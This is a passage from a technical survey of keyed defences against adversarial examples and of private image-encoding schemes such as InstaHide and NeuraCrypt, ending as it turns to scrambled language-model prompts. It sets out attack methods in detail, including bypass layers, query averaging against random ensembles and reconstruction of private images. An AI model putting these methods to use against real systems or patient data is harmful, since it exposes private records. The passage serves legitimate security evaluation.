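where $\Phi_\phi$ is the small network with weights $\phi$, $p_{i,j}$ is a pixel's position and $x(p_{i,j})$ is its colour. A CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values turns into 262,144 numbers, and an ordinary classifier learns from those.

The networks for all images must start from the same weights. Two networks that start from different weights can reproduce the same image with quite different activations, which would leave the classifier with no consistent pattern to learn.

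The protection also depends on the small network copying the picture only roughly. Rusu and colleagues tried 100 passes and used the small network's output instead of its middle layer, which gave an almost exact copy. Clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, but the protection disappeared because an attacker could again treat the transformation as doing nothing. LINAC also roughly doubles the computation for each prediction, because fitting the small network takes about as much computation as running the large classifier.

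### Guessed keys and borrowed adversarial examples

The attacker in these tests again has everything except the key, including the classifier's weights, but cannot query the system under the correct key.

With the correct key, the classifier got 93.08% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right. Rusu and colleagues also tried 100,000 random keys on batches of 100 images. Accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best key reached 57%. Guessing classes at random would score 10%, so images remain partly recognisable to the classifier under a wrong key, which would be a serious flaw in a cipher. But neighbouring seeds give unrelated starting weights, so an attacker can't improve a guess step by step, as the guided search did against bit flipping. A 64-bit key is short by cryptographic standards, although each guess requires fitting a new network to every test image.

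In the next attacks, the attacker computed alterations on other networks and tried them on the protected one. In one variant, the attacker changed LINAC to output its rough copy of the picture, trained ten networks on such copies, and used the approximate gradients that had defeated JPEG compression. The table gives the share of test images that the protected network still classified correctly under all four attack methods.

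| Where the attacker computed the alterations | Limit of 8/255 | L2 limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Ten LINAC networks with guessed keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| A network adversarially trained for the 8/255 limit | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Ten networks trained on rough copies | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| A network adversarially trained for the L2 limit | 39.20% | 71.92% |
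| All 23 of these networks together | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| The stolen classifier with a bypass | 35.32% | 61.23% |

Training copies with guessed keys was one of the least effective attacks on LINAC, although it is the obvious way to attack a keyed defence. Using a single adversarially trained network, made without any knowledge of LINAC, lowered accuracy far more, as it had against block shuffling. A designer who tested only guessed keys would have reported 75.64% accuracy under the 8/255 limit, about twice what remained after the other attacks.

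### The bypass attack on LINAC

For the bypass, Rusu and colleagues replaced LINAC with one convolutional layer, which computes 256 numbers for each pixel from that pixel and its eight neighbours. They trained only this layer, leaving the stolen classifier unchanged. The combination classified 95.35% of unaltered test images correctly, more than the real system with the real key. Alterations computed using this combination reduced the real system's accuracy to 35.32% under the 8/255 limit and 61.23% under the L2 limit.

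The bypass classifier had a robust accuracy of 0%. It consists of the defended classifier's weights behind one simple layer, so those weights do not resist adversarial examples once an attacker can compute gradients through them. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the apparent robustness comes largely from LINAC hindering the attacks. The attacks found adversarial examples under the real key for most images within the 8/255 limit. The 0% result doesn't prove that every image has one, since small changes to pixels might not produce the activations the attacker needs.

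The attack may have failed on the remaining images because the bypass layer imitates LINAC poorly. LINAC fits its small network to the whole image, so each activation can depend on distant pixels, while each output of the bypass layer depends only on a 3-by-3 patch. Rusu and colleagues plotted the boundaries between classes around five test images and found that the bypass classifier's were much smoother than the real classifier's. A larger bypass layer might work better.

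Rusu and colleagues say that they make no claim of robustness. An attack tries only some of the alterations within the limit, so its result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Rusu and colleagues also list the transfer and bypass results separately, but an attacker could use both, and the combined figure might be well below 35.32%.

That upper bound is already low. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, lists an adversarially trained network with 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy under the same 8/255 limit, against attackers who knew everything about the network. LINAC's robust accuracy was at most about half as high, against an attacker without the key.

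### Combining networks with different keys

In *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues extended their earlier permutation defence with an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers the system combines. Each member first applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then uses a secret key to flip the signs of some of the finer patterns and converts the result back into an image that looks almost unchanged. A classifier trained for that key scores the image, and the system adds up the members' scores. In an optional version, another key determines whose scores to include.

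Taran and colleagues again assume an attacker who knows the design and the training data but lacks the keys and cannot see inside the system. They tested on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They computed Carlini–Wagner alterations on an ordinary network and applied them to the CIFAR-10 ensemble. Two versions of the attack had no effect, and the third succeeded about 2% of the time. However, the same alterations also mostly failed against a second ordinary network with no key, so the result is weak evidence that the keys protect the ensemble.

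They also ran the OnePixel attack, which changes one, three or five pixels and uses only the system's outputs. It raised the error of unprotected CIFAR-10 networks to between about 35% and 80%, but had practically no effect on the ensemble. But the ensemble includes a filter that replaces any pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours, such as those this attack produces. The filter doesn't use a key, and it may explain much of this resistance.

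In *Ensemble of Key-Based Models*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) combined networks with different keys and block sizes by voting, to stop attacks that use only a system's outputs. They reported a clean accuracy of 95.56%.

### Random ensembles of vision transformers

Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) then added a random choice in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformer Models*. They start from a public vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They retrain four copies, each on images shuffled inside 16-by-16 blocks with a different key. For each query, the system runs all four copies and averages three or four of the results, chosen at random.

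*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) reported the main evaluation a year later. It used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three of the attacks follow gradients. The fourth, Square, makes random changes and keeps those that move the system's scores toward a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255. APGD-ce is one of the gradient attacks.

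| System | Unaltered images | APGD-ce | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| One keyed network | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed networks, all averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed networks, random choice | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| Five keyed networks, random choice | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |

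The result for one keyed network confirms a weakness that AprilPyone and Kiya's tests did not reveal. The Square attack reduced accuracy from 97.69% to 0.43% by querying the system under the correct key, without any information about the shuffle. Rusu and colleagues' threat model excludes such queries, so their figures do not cover a deployed LINAC system that anyone can query.

The gradient attacks had almost no effect on the ensembles. In one case, accuracy under APGD-ce was slightly higher than accuracy on unaltered images. This suggests that the attacker was following a useless gradient, and it is very weak evidence of how close the nearest adversarial examples are.

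Iijima and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and how the defence works, and has the training data and the pre-trained models, but not the keys. It is unclear whether the attacker also has the retrained weights, which the bypass attack needs. Their definition of a white-box attack includes access to a model's parameters, but the only models on their list of what the attacker has are the pre-trained ones.

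Under APGD-ce, the random ensemble of four kept 98.22% accuracy with no keys leaked, 95.65% with one leaked, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. The ensemble therefore tolerates one leaked key, which a single keyed network does not, but two leaked keys cause most of the drop in accuracy.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the random ensemble kept 66.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.37% when the system always averaged all four networks. Iijima and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the top entries in RobustBench, the best of which kept 71.07% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet. But the comparison is unfair, as it is for other keyed defences. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from RobustBench because randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, often without making the classifier much more robust. They also excluded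 classifiers that run an optimisation for each input, as LINAC does.

### Averaging out the random choice

The protection against Square depends almost entirely on the random choice, since the same kind of ensemble without it falls to 1.54%. With four networks, the only possible selections are all four or one of the four groups of three, so each image has at most five possible answers.

An attacker can send the same image several times and average the scores. If the system favours no network over another, each network counts equally in the long run, so the average approaches

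$$\frac{1}{4}\left(s_1(x) + s_2(x) + s_3(x) + s_4(x)\right),$$

where $s_i(x)$ stands for the scores from network $i$. This is exactly the output of the ensemble without a random choice. By repeating each query, perhaps ten or twenty times, an attacker could run Square against a close approximation of the system that it has already defeated. Square needs the scores anyway, so the attacker needs no new kind of access, only more queries.

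The alterations found this way would also work on the random system. An image that fools the average of all four networks fools the random ensemble whenever it selects all four. The image must also fool at least one group of three, because the average over the four possible groups of three equals the average over all four networks. If the system chooses between three and four networks with equal probability, the image succeeds at least ½ + ½ × ¼ = 62.5% of the time. Square found such images for 98.46% of the test set when the ensemble had no random selection. If the random ensemble uses the same four networks, its accuracy on those images would be at most about 38%, half the reported 76.29%.

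Iijima and colleagues report results for the standard attacks but not for repeated queries. This calculation shows that the adversarial examples exist, but not how many queries an attacker would need to find them. An operator could limit queries, though that would also protect a system without keys.

### The missing bypass test and outside evaluations

The designers of these ensembles report no bypass attack on any of them. Taran and colleagues listed a study of bypasses as future work. The 2024 preprints on random ensembles do not cite Rusu and colleagues or report the attack. These preprints include a short version, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya's *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. Neither of the 2023 ImageNet papers by MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya tests the bypass, though the second cites Rusu and colleagues.

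An attacker with the retrained weights could train one stand-in for each network in a random ensemble. A 16-by-16 colour block holds 768 values, so the linear layer's matrix would have 589,824 entries instead of 2,304, still far fewer than the 86 million weights in a vision transformer of this type. The leaked-key results suggest that good stand-ins for two of the four networks might be enough, but whether training would find them is an open question.

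There also seem to be no independent evaluations from 2025 or 2026 of LINAC, the keyed ensembles or the 2023 ImageNet defences, so the evidence still consists of attacks that the designers chose and ran themselves. Such tests can rule out failures that take little effort to find. Iijima and colleagues found that single keyed networks are weak against Square, and Rusu and colleagues found most of LINAC's weaknesses.

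However, designers can easily choose a weak attack by accident. MaungMaung and colleagues' fully retrained network with 4-by-4 blocks kept 81.45% accuracy against an attack with guessed keys, which they call "adaptive", and 78.76% against alterations computed on the public network, which they call non-adaptive. The adaptive attack was weaker even though it used knowledge of the defence, so its failure is poor evidence that better-designed attacks would fail.

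There is a similar doubt about the secret first and last layers in MaungMaung and colleagues' other design. Accuracy against alterations made with the public network was the same whether the defender held one secret set of layers or five. When the attacker prepared five sets instead of one, the attack's success rate rose from 8.46% to 14.77%. MaungMaung and colleagues did not report results for more than five sets, so it is unclear how high the rate could go.

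Croce and colleagues point out that many defences fell to new adaptive attacks even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Rusu and colleagues have released LINAC's code and the weights of the defended classifier, so outsiders can attack it under the threat model its designers used. Failed attacks by several skilled groups would be much better evidence of LINAC's robustness than the current lack of published attempts.

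## InstaHide, NeuraCrypt and other encodings of private training images

Instance encoding is a way to let outsiders train a network on private images. A hospital, for example, could transform each of its X-rays so that nobody can recognise the patient, then publish the transformed X-rays with their diagnoses for anyone to train an ordinary network on. This requires releasing the transformed images, whereas a defence against adversarial examples can keep them inside the system.

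The alternatives to instance encoding all have drawbacks. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own images and shares only gradients, but attackers have reconstructed images from gradients. Homomorphic encryption and related cryptographic methods hide the images properly but make training far slower. Differential privacy adds enough random noise that the trained network barely depends on any one image, but the noise lowers accuracy. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) cites an accuracy of 72.0% on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. Instance encoding is attractive because it is meant to provide privacy with almost no loss of accuracy or speed and no change to the training software.

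### Learnable image encryption

Block scrambling, which its designers call learnable image encryption, is an early form of instance encoding. *Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) compares three such schemes.

| Scheme | Changes inside each block | Changes to the order of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | Shuffles pixels and turns some values into negatives | None |
| Extended Tanaka | Shuffles pixels and turns some values into negatives | Shuffles the blocks |
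| Encryption-then-Compression | Rotates and flips the block and swaps its colour channels | Shuffles the blocks |

In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has encrypted pictures but no originals. Suppose the Tanaka scheme scrambles every block the same way. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so if two positions in the scrambled block rise and fall together across thousands of blocks, they were probably neighbours. If one tends to fall when the other rises, the key turned one of them into a negative. These correlations should let an attacker narrow the original layout of a block to a few possibilities, such as a mirror image or a negative of the whole picture, and then pick the right one by eye.

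Encryption-then-Compression keeps the contents of each block together, so the edges of neighbouring blocks still match. An attacker can treat the picture as a jigsaw puzzle in which each piece has 48 possible versions (eight orientations times six orders of the colour channels). Ranke and colleagues cite attacks that use puzzle solvers to reconstruct pictures scrambled this way.

Ranke and colleagues trained networks on encrypted photographs of 15 kinds of animal, and every scheme allowed accuracy well above the 6.67% expected from guessing (a network trained on ordinary photographs reached 87.00%). They then cut encrypted pictures into 16, 36 or 64 pieces, shuffled the pieces and trained a network to put them back in order. It succeeded with several of the keyed transformations, although it had never seen an unencrypted picture. When they tested it on pictures encrypted with a different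 key, its accuracy fell to near chance, so the network had learned regularities produced by the fixed key. This is not decryption, but a sound cipher would leave no such regularities to learn. They warn that the measures designers usually report, such as entropy or the number of keys, do not establish resistance to reconstruction.

Recent schemes mostly use vision transformers. In *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025), a transformer reached 96.35% on encrypted CIFAR-10 images and 97.98% on plain ones. *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025) applies a similar combination to medical images. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) replaces shuffling with a secret matrix $E$. It writes out each block as a list of numbers $b_i$ and computes

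$$\hat{b}_i = b_i E^{\top}.$$

If $E$ mixes all the values in a block, the edges of neighbouring blocks no longer match, so a puzzle solver that compares edges should fail. The transformer still works because its first layer can absorb $E$, just as it can absorb a block shuffle.

Resisting puzzle solvers is only weak evidence of security, however. Because the transformation is still fixed and linear, blocks of zeros stay zero and identical blocks stay identical, so the black background of an X-ray would show the rough outline of the body. If the blocks are 16 by 16 colour pixels, each contains 768 values, and an attacker who knows the originals of 768 linearly independent blocks can solve for $E$ exactly. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 blocks, so four known pictures could be enough.

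### How InstaHide encodes an image

InstaHide avoids a fixed key. Huang and colleagues built it on Mixup, a training technique that blends images and their labels. In the version that they consider more secure, the owner encodes a private image $x_1$ as follows:

1. Pick one more private image, $x_2$, and $k-2$ images from a large public collection such as ImageNet. The authors recommend a total of $k = 4$ to 6.
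2. Draw random weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ that add up to 1, with none above 0.65.
3. Add up the weighted images.
4. Flip the sign of each value in the result with probability ½.

Written as a formula, the encoded image is

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ \left(\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k\right),$$

where the mask $\sigma$ is a list of random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The owner first shifts the values of every image so that they average zero, which is why there are negative values to flip. The label is a blend too, $\tilde{y} = \lambda_1 y_1 + \lambda_2 y_2$, so a mixture might carry the label "0.3 bird, 0.2 aeroplane". The owner encodes every private image again, with fresh random choices, for each pass through the training data. Huang and colleagues call these choices a one-time key.

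A network trained this way with $k = 6$ classified 89.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about five percentage points below ordinary training. The system encodes each test image ten times and averages the predictions. On CIFAR-10 the network did about as well on unencoded test images, but on ImageNet the accuracy of a version that mixed only private images fell from 72.6% to 1.4% when the test images were unencoded.

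The claim of security depended on the mask, because Huang and colleagues showed that mixing alone is weak. The inner product of two images (the sum of the products of their corresponding values) is close to zero if the images are unrelated. An attacker can therefore identify the public images in a mixture by computing its inner product with each candidate, and then subtract them. The mask's random signs make this test fail. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to search either all combinations of $k-2$ public images (about $10^{28}$ for ImageNet with $k = 6$) or all possible masks.

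The InstaHide paper describes a lightweight method that does not aim for the strength of ciphers such as RSA. The same researchers made a stronger claim in their slides for a talk, *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020). The slides state that the encoding reveals nothing about the data unless an attacker solves a hard computational problem, and compare this with the security of e-commerce.

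### Removing the mask

Suppose that a mixture has the four values

$$(0.40,\ -0.48,\ 0.36,\ -0.20)$$

and that the random mask is $(-1, +1, +1, -1)$. InstaHide publishes $(-0.40, -0.48, 0.36, 0.20)$. An attacker who takes absolute values gets

$$(0.40,\ 0.48,\ 0.36,\ 0.20).$$

All 16 possible masks lead to this same list, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the owner used. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values and therefore $2^{3072}$ possible masks, but taking absolute values removes any of them in one step.

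The mask destroys some information, because the original signs are lost, but it leaves the size of every value unchanged. The published signs are random, so an attacker can ignore them. Huang and colleagues themselves note in a footnote that flipping signs at random is equivalent to keeping only the absolute values. The number of possible masks therefore doesn't measure how much work an attack takes.

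### The attack on the public challenge

Huang and colleagues published 5,000 encodings as a challenge for attackers. They made the encodings with $k = 6$ from 100 private images, which they kept secret. Each encoding contains two private images, so each private image appears in about 100 encodings. Carlini, Deng and colleagues solved the challenge in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They first took absolute values, then worked in three stages.

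**Similarity scoring.** The attackers made their own encodings from standard image collections and trained a network to judge whether two encodings share a private image. The network was right on 91% of new pairs. They then used it to score every pair of encodings in the challenge.

To cluster the encodings, a program started from each one and built a group by repeatedly adding the encoding most similar to those already in the group. Groups built around the same private image overlapped heavily, so the program could reduce them to 100 clusters, one for each private image. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a cluster at once to judge whether it belonged there, and was right 96% of the time. Because InstaHide always mixes two private images, a standard optimisation method then assigned every encoding to exactly two clusters.

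**Reconstruction.** The attackers now knew which private images each encoding contained, and they could read the weights from the published labels. (When both images belong to the same class, the label gives only the sum of the two weights, so the attackers assumed equal shares.) Let $A$ be the unknown table of private images, with 100 rows, and $B$ the table of 5,000 encodings. Let $M$ hold the weights, so that each row of $M$ has two entries that are not zero. The attackers in effect used gradient descent to solve

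$$\min_A \big\| \, |MA| - |B| \, \big\|^2,$$

where the bars around $MA$ and $B$ mean absolute values. Each pixel value of the 100 private images is an unknown with about 100 noisy measurements. The public images are the noise, and they largely average out.

A tiny extra network corrected the colours. The attack took under an hour and recovered all 100 images, which looked nearly identical to the originals.

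Carlini and colleagues could check this because they had also found a flaw in the challenge's software. It drew the masks and other random choices from an ordinary random number generator with only $2^{32}$ possible starting values. They tried all of them in a little over an hour on 100 processor cores, and so recovered the actual mask, weights and choice of images for every encoding. The flaw is easy to fix, and the main attack doesn't need it. But the mask, which was supposed to act as encryption, made the challenge easier to break, since publishing absolute values would have left no mask to undo and so prevented this extra attack.

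Mixing in more images does not help either, because as $k$ grows, the sum of the public images looks more like simple random noise, which suits the reconstruction step. Carlini and colleagues also attacked InstaHide when the owner releases only one encoding of each image. They trained a network to guess the missing signs, then searched for the public images in the mixture and subtracted them. In a test with $k = 4$, they identified all three public images mixed with the private one in 69% of cases. This attack requires the exact public collection, which the challenge did not release.

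### The reply from InstaHide's designers

Huang and colleagues responded that the attack covers only the most vulnerable use of InstaHide, in which the owner releases the encodings. In federated learning, an attacker sees only gradients computed from the encodings and would first have to recover the encodings. This is a fair limit on what the attack demonstrated, but their earlier argument for security in federated learning considered an attacker who had all the encodings. They conjectured that even this attacker could not tell which encodings came from the same image. That conjecture is false for the challenge set, so whatever protection federated learning adds now needs a separate argument.

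The designers also objected that the attack requires too much computation. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and Huang and colleagues estimated more than 2,000 hours on a graphics processor for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. An attacker could rent that much computing for perhaps a few thousand dollars. They replaced their original conjecture, that an attack takes time $N^{k-2}$ for $N$ public images, with a much weaker one, that it takes more than the cube of the number of private images. Doubling the dataset multiplies the attacker's work by eight, whereas adding one bit to a good cipher's key doubles the work of guessing it.

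They also doubted that the attack would give correct results on large datasets, which is a stronger objection. In the challenge, each encoding shares a private image with about 200 of the 5,000 encodings. If the similarity network wrongly linked 9% of unrelated pairs, each encoding would also have about 430 false links. With 50,000 private images encoded 50 times each, each encoding would still have about 200 true links but about 225,000 false ones. The clustering might then need a much more accurate network.

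Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that an owner can easily defeat the attack by Carlini and colleagues by using data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping, shifting or cropping training images, before encoding. The attack fails because its reconstruction step assumes that a given pixel of a private image is in the same place in every encoding. Luo and colleagues then broke the augmented version too. Taking the augmentation into account, they used one network to find encodings that probably share a private image and another to fuse them into a clean picture.

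### NeuraCrypt's private random network

NeuraCrypt came out in the same year. It mixes nothing and uses a complicated secret function instead. Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, had a hospital in mind that publishes its X-rays for anyone to use. The hospital creates a neural network with random weights, never trains it, and keeps the weights secret as the key. It encodes each X-ray like this:

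1. Cut the image, of 256 by 256 pixels, into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Pass each patch through several random layers, with a step between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU).
3. Add a secret random list of numbers that depends on where the patch was in the image, and apply one last random layer. The patch is now a list of 2,048 numbers.
4. Shuffle the 256 encoded patches into a new random order for every image.

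A network can use the position lists to work out roughly where each patch belongs, even after the shuffle. The hospital publishes the encoded patches with the diagnoses, and outsiders train a vision transformer on them.

Yala and colleagues tested networks on real X-rays and measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over five conditions, networks trained on one hospital's encoded images scored 80%, the same as networks trained on the originals. When two hospitals each used their own secret encoder and pooled the encoded images, the average was 82%, again the same as with unencoded images.

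The NeuraCrypt paper also proves a privacy theorem, but for a different encoder. This encoder is a table that replaces every possible X-ray with another possible X-ray with the same diagnosis, and the hospital picks one such table at random. An attacker with unlimited computing power, who knows every possible X-ray and its diagnosis, then learns nothing from the encoded images beyond the diagnoses. The hospital cannot pick such a table in practice, because it would already need to know all possible X-rays and their diagnoses.

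A further theorem shows that applying another independently chosen encoder after the first never reduces privacy. Yala and colleagues took this as a reason to stack random layers, although the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. They state that their guarantees do not extend to the real NeuraCrypt, so for that they relied on tests. In one, an attacker tried to imitate the secret encoder by matching the overall statistics of its outputs. This worked against a single linear layer but failed against NeuraCrypt, where the imitation was worse than always guessing the average output. Yala and colleagues acknowledged that better attacks might succeed and published a challenge.

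### Turning a small advantage into a complete match

In Challenge 1, the attacker gets a set of original X-rays and their encodings in random order, and must match each X-ray to its encoding. If the encoding were secure, the attacker would expect about one correct match by luck, however large the set. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine.

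The attackers began with single patches. They generated many random encoders and trained networks to predict, from simple statistics such as the mean and spread of the values, whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The networks were trained without access to the hospital's encoder, but their predictions were correct up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A whole image has 256 patches, so the attackers could combine weak evidence from each. They did not know the order of the encoded patches, but they could look for the pairing of original and encoded patches with the best total score. That score distinguished matching from non-matching images with more than 95% accuracy. This is not enough for a full break, because each encoding has one correct original and 14,642 wrong ones, and a 5% error rate would leave over 700 false candidates. The best overall matching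 at this stage was correct for only about 2% of images.

The attackers next used the secret position lists. Two encoded patches from the same place in different images contain the same list, so their inner product tends to be larger. This let the attackers put the patches of all the encodings into one common order. They did not yet know which order it was, but they could work it out from the rough matching, because the wrong matches behaved like noise and the few correct ones all indicated the same order. With the patches in place, they could compare images more accurately, and repeating these steps raised the share of correct matches to about half.

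The attackers then trained a copy of the secret encoder on the matched pairs. Each encoding contains 256 × 2,048 numbers, about half a million, so 60 correct pairs provide enough equations to determine the encoder's roughly 30 million weights. Training worked even though some pairs were wrong. The attackers encoded each original with the copy and looked for the closest published encoding, which matched all of them correctly. On the challenge set, they could match them all even without the copy. Adding layers to the encoder did not prevent the attack, which completely broke encoders with 2, 7 and 15 layers on the attackers' own test images.

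### The dispute over Challenge 2

In a statement printed in the attack paper, Yala and colleagues replied that the main challenge, Challenge 2, remains unsolved. In it, the attacker has the encodings and a separate collection of similar X-rays, but not the originals. They argued that this is the realistic case, because someone who already has all the originals has no reason to attack. They blamed the break on their use of ReLU steps.

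The point about realism is partly right, because the attack needs some originals, and Carlini and colleagues say themselves that NeuraCrypt can, for now, safely protect data when only the encodings are public. But an attacker may well hold some originals without knowing everything about them. An insurer with copies of some patients' X-rays could match them to the encodings and learn the diagnosis that the hospital published with each one. Yala and colleagues had also defined their threat model with an attacker who knows every possible image, which is more than Challenge 1 provides, and it is hard to set that attacker aside after the scheme fails.

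Carlini and colleagues declined to work on Challenge 2. They gave an example of a completely insecure scheme that would pass it, so passing it would be little evidence of security. Yala and colleagues dispute the example. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that a hospital cannot recall published data, so an attack found ten years later would expose today's patients.

They proved a theorem of their own about the ideal encoder. Suppose an encoding has the two properties of the random table: over the random choice of key, any two images with the same label have exactly the same distribution of encodings, and each encoding is itself an image with the correct label. Suppose also that a learning algorithm does better than chance on the encodings. Then anyone who can run the encoder with keys of their choice can build an almost perfect classifier from two labelled images, one of each class.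 To do so, they encode the two images many times with different keys, which gives as good a training set as encoding thousands of different images. They train the learning algorithm on this set, then classify any new image by encoding it many times and taking a majority vote.

Such an encoder must already contain the answer that the hospital wants outsiders to find. NeuraCrypt draws its weights without using any diagnoses, so it cannot come close to the ideal. Yala and colleagues object that other perfectly private encoders might exist, and that nobody has proved neural networks unsuitable as encoders. The theorem leaves both possibilities open.

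### What the impossibility theorem says

In the paper that broke InstaHide, Carlini and colleagues also proved more generally that no encoding of a training set can be both useful and private, under precise definitions of the two terms.

"Useful" means that a network trained on the encoded set classifies at least 51% of new, unencoded images correctly on a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes for half of all images. The training may fail with a small probability $\delta$. The scheme has to work for a question and also for its opposite, and the encoder learns about the question only from the labels. (Otherwise it could ignore the images and output a description of the right answer.)

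"Private" refers to a game similar to the chosen-plaintext game for ciphers. The attacker chooses a labelling rule and two training sets of $n$ images that differ in a single image, with the same label in both. A challenger encodes one of the sets, picked by a coin toss, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct answer minus ½, and a private encoding keeps it negligible. The theorem says that for any useful encoding, some efficient attacker has an advantage of at least

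$$\frac{0.99 - 2\delta}{3n}.$$

The proof starts from a large difference and divides it into small steps. Take photographs of cats and dogs, half of them taken outdoors. If the training set labels dogs "yes", a network trained on the encoded set will mostly say yes to dogs. If the set labels cats "yes", the network will mostly say yes to cats. An attacker can therefore train a network on an encoded set, test it on fresh photographs, and tell almost every time which rule the owner used. Now turn one training set into the other in three stages:

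| Training set | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All dogs | All cats | Dog |
| After stage 1 | Outdoor dogs | Indoor cats | Dog, outdoors |
| After stage 2 | Outdoor cats | Indoor dogs | Outdoors, cat |
| After stage 3 | All cats | All dogs | Cat |

Each stage takes at most $n$ swaps, and each swap replaces one photograph with another that has the same label. Within each stage, a single rule fits all the labels. The results of the attacker's test differ by at least $0.99 - 2\delta$ between the first and last training sets, which are at most $3n$ swaps apart, so at least one swap accounts for at least $1/(3n)$ of that difference. In the game, the attacker chooses the training sets just before and after that swap.

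In practice this advantage can be tiny. With 5,000 images and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula guarantees that some attacker is right about 50.006% of the time. Cryptographers still count that as a failure, because a negligible advantage has to shrink faster than $1/n$, but a hospital might reasonably accept it. The reconstructed pictures ruled out a scheme like InstaHide for ordinary purposes, which the theorem alone would not have done.

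A companion theorem is more worrying for schemes that encode images one by one. It assumes that networks trained on the same encoding can answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions about the images with a low enough error rate. An attacker trains a network for each question, runs them all on one encoding, and gets a rough list of the hidden image's properties. Comparing this list with a known image shows whether the encoding came from it. The attacker's advantage does not shrink as the dataset grows. If the encoding serves only one question, a further theorem shows that either an attacker can tell encodings apart or someone could use the scheme to build a classifier with almost no errors.

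These theorems do not cover every keyed scheme. The 51% condition concerns unencoded images, but NeuraCrypt's networks work only on encoded ones. Carlini and colleagues say in their NeuraCrypt paper that their original definitions left out secret keys, but that the same attacks apply if the attacker can get images of their choice encoded under the key.

### Weaker forms of privacy

Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out encodings that prevent an attacker from recovering images. An encoding might reveal that an X-ray shows a large heart, and so lose the game, without letting anyone reconstruct the X-ray. InstaHide also failed to prevent image recovery, but that does not show that every other scheme would fail. The theorems do not rule out differential privacy either, since it allows a small, measured leak about each image.

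Some later work defines privacy by how hard the data are to recover. *PAC Privacy* (2022) measures this difficulty for data drawn from a given distribution, whereas differential privacy considers the worst case. It estimates how much protection is needed by simulating the processing many times, so nobody has to analyse the algorithm by hand. However, the guarantee depends on the distribution and may not protect an unusual patient as well as a typical one.

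NeuraCrypt's successor, *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022), combines random layers, which act as the key, with layers trained to make images harder to re-identify. It uses a narrower measure of privacy, the number of guesses an attacker needs to match a single encoded image to its original. NeuraCrypt failed a similar test. The extra protection reduces accuracy. X-ray classifiers reached an average AUC of 78% with Syfer, 86% on the original images and 53% with a method based on differential privacy. Yala and colleagues estimate the number of guesses by training their own attacker, so a more skilful one might need far fewer.

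## Scrambled prompts and hidden states sent to language models

A hospital that publishes encoded X-rays for training hides them once, but someone who uses a remote language model has to hide every new prompt, and usually the answers too, from the company that runs the model. Cryptographic protocols can do this, but they take thousands of times longer than ordinary inference, according to *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025). In faster schemes, the user scrambles the prompt into a form that the model can still process.

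A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, numbered list called the vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer turns these lists into new ones, called hidden states, one per token. Some schemes replace the token numbers using a secret table. Others shuffle or rotate the embeddings or hidden states, or add random noise to them.

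### Schemes that reveal permuted states

In STIP, a scheme from 2024, the model's developer gives the user a secret permutation matrix $\pi$ and gives the server a copy of the model with its weights rearranged to match. The user sends $X\pi$, where each row of $X$ is the embedding of one token. If a layer multiplies its input by $W$, the server holds $\pi^{\top} W \pi'$ instead, and

$$(X\pi)(\pi^{\top} W \pi') = XW\pi'.$$

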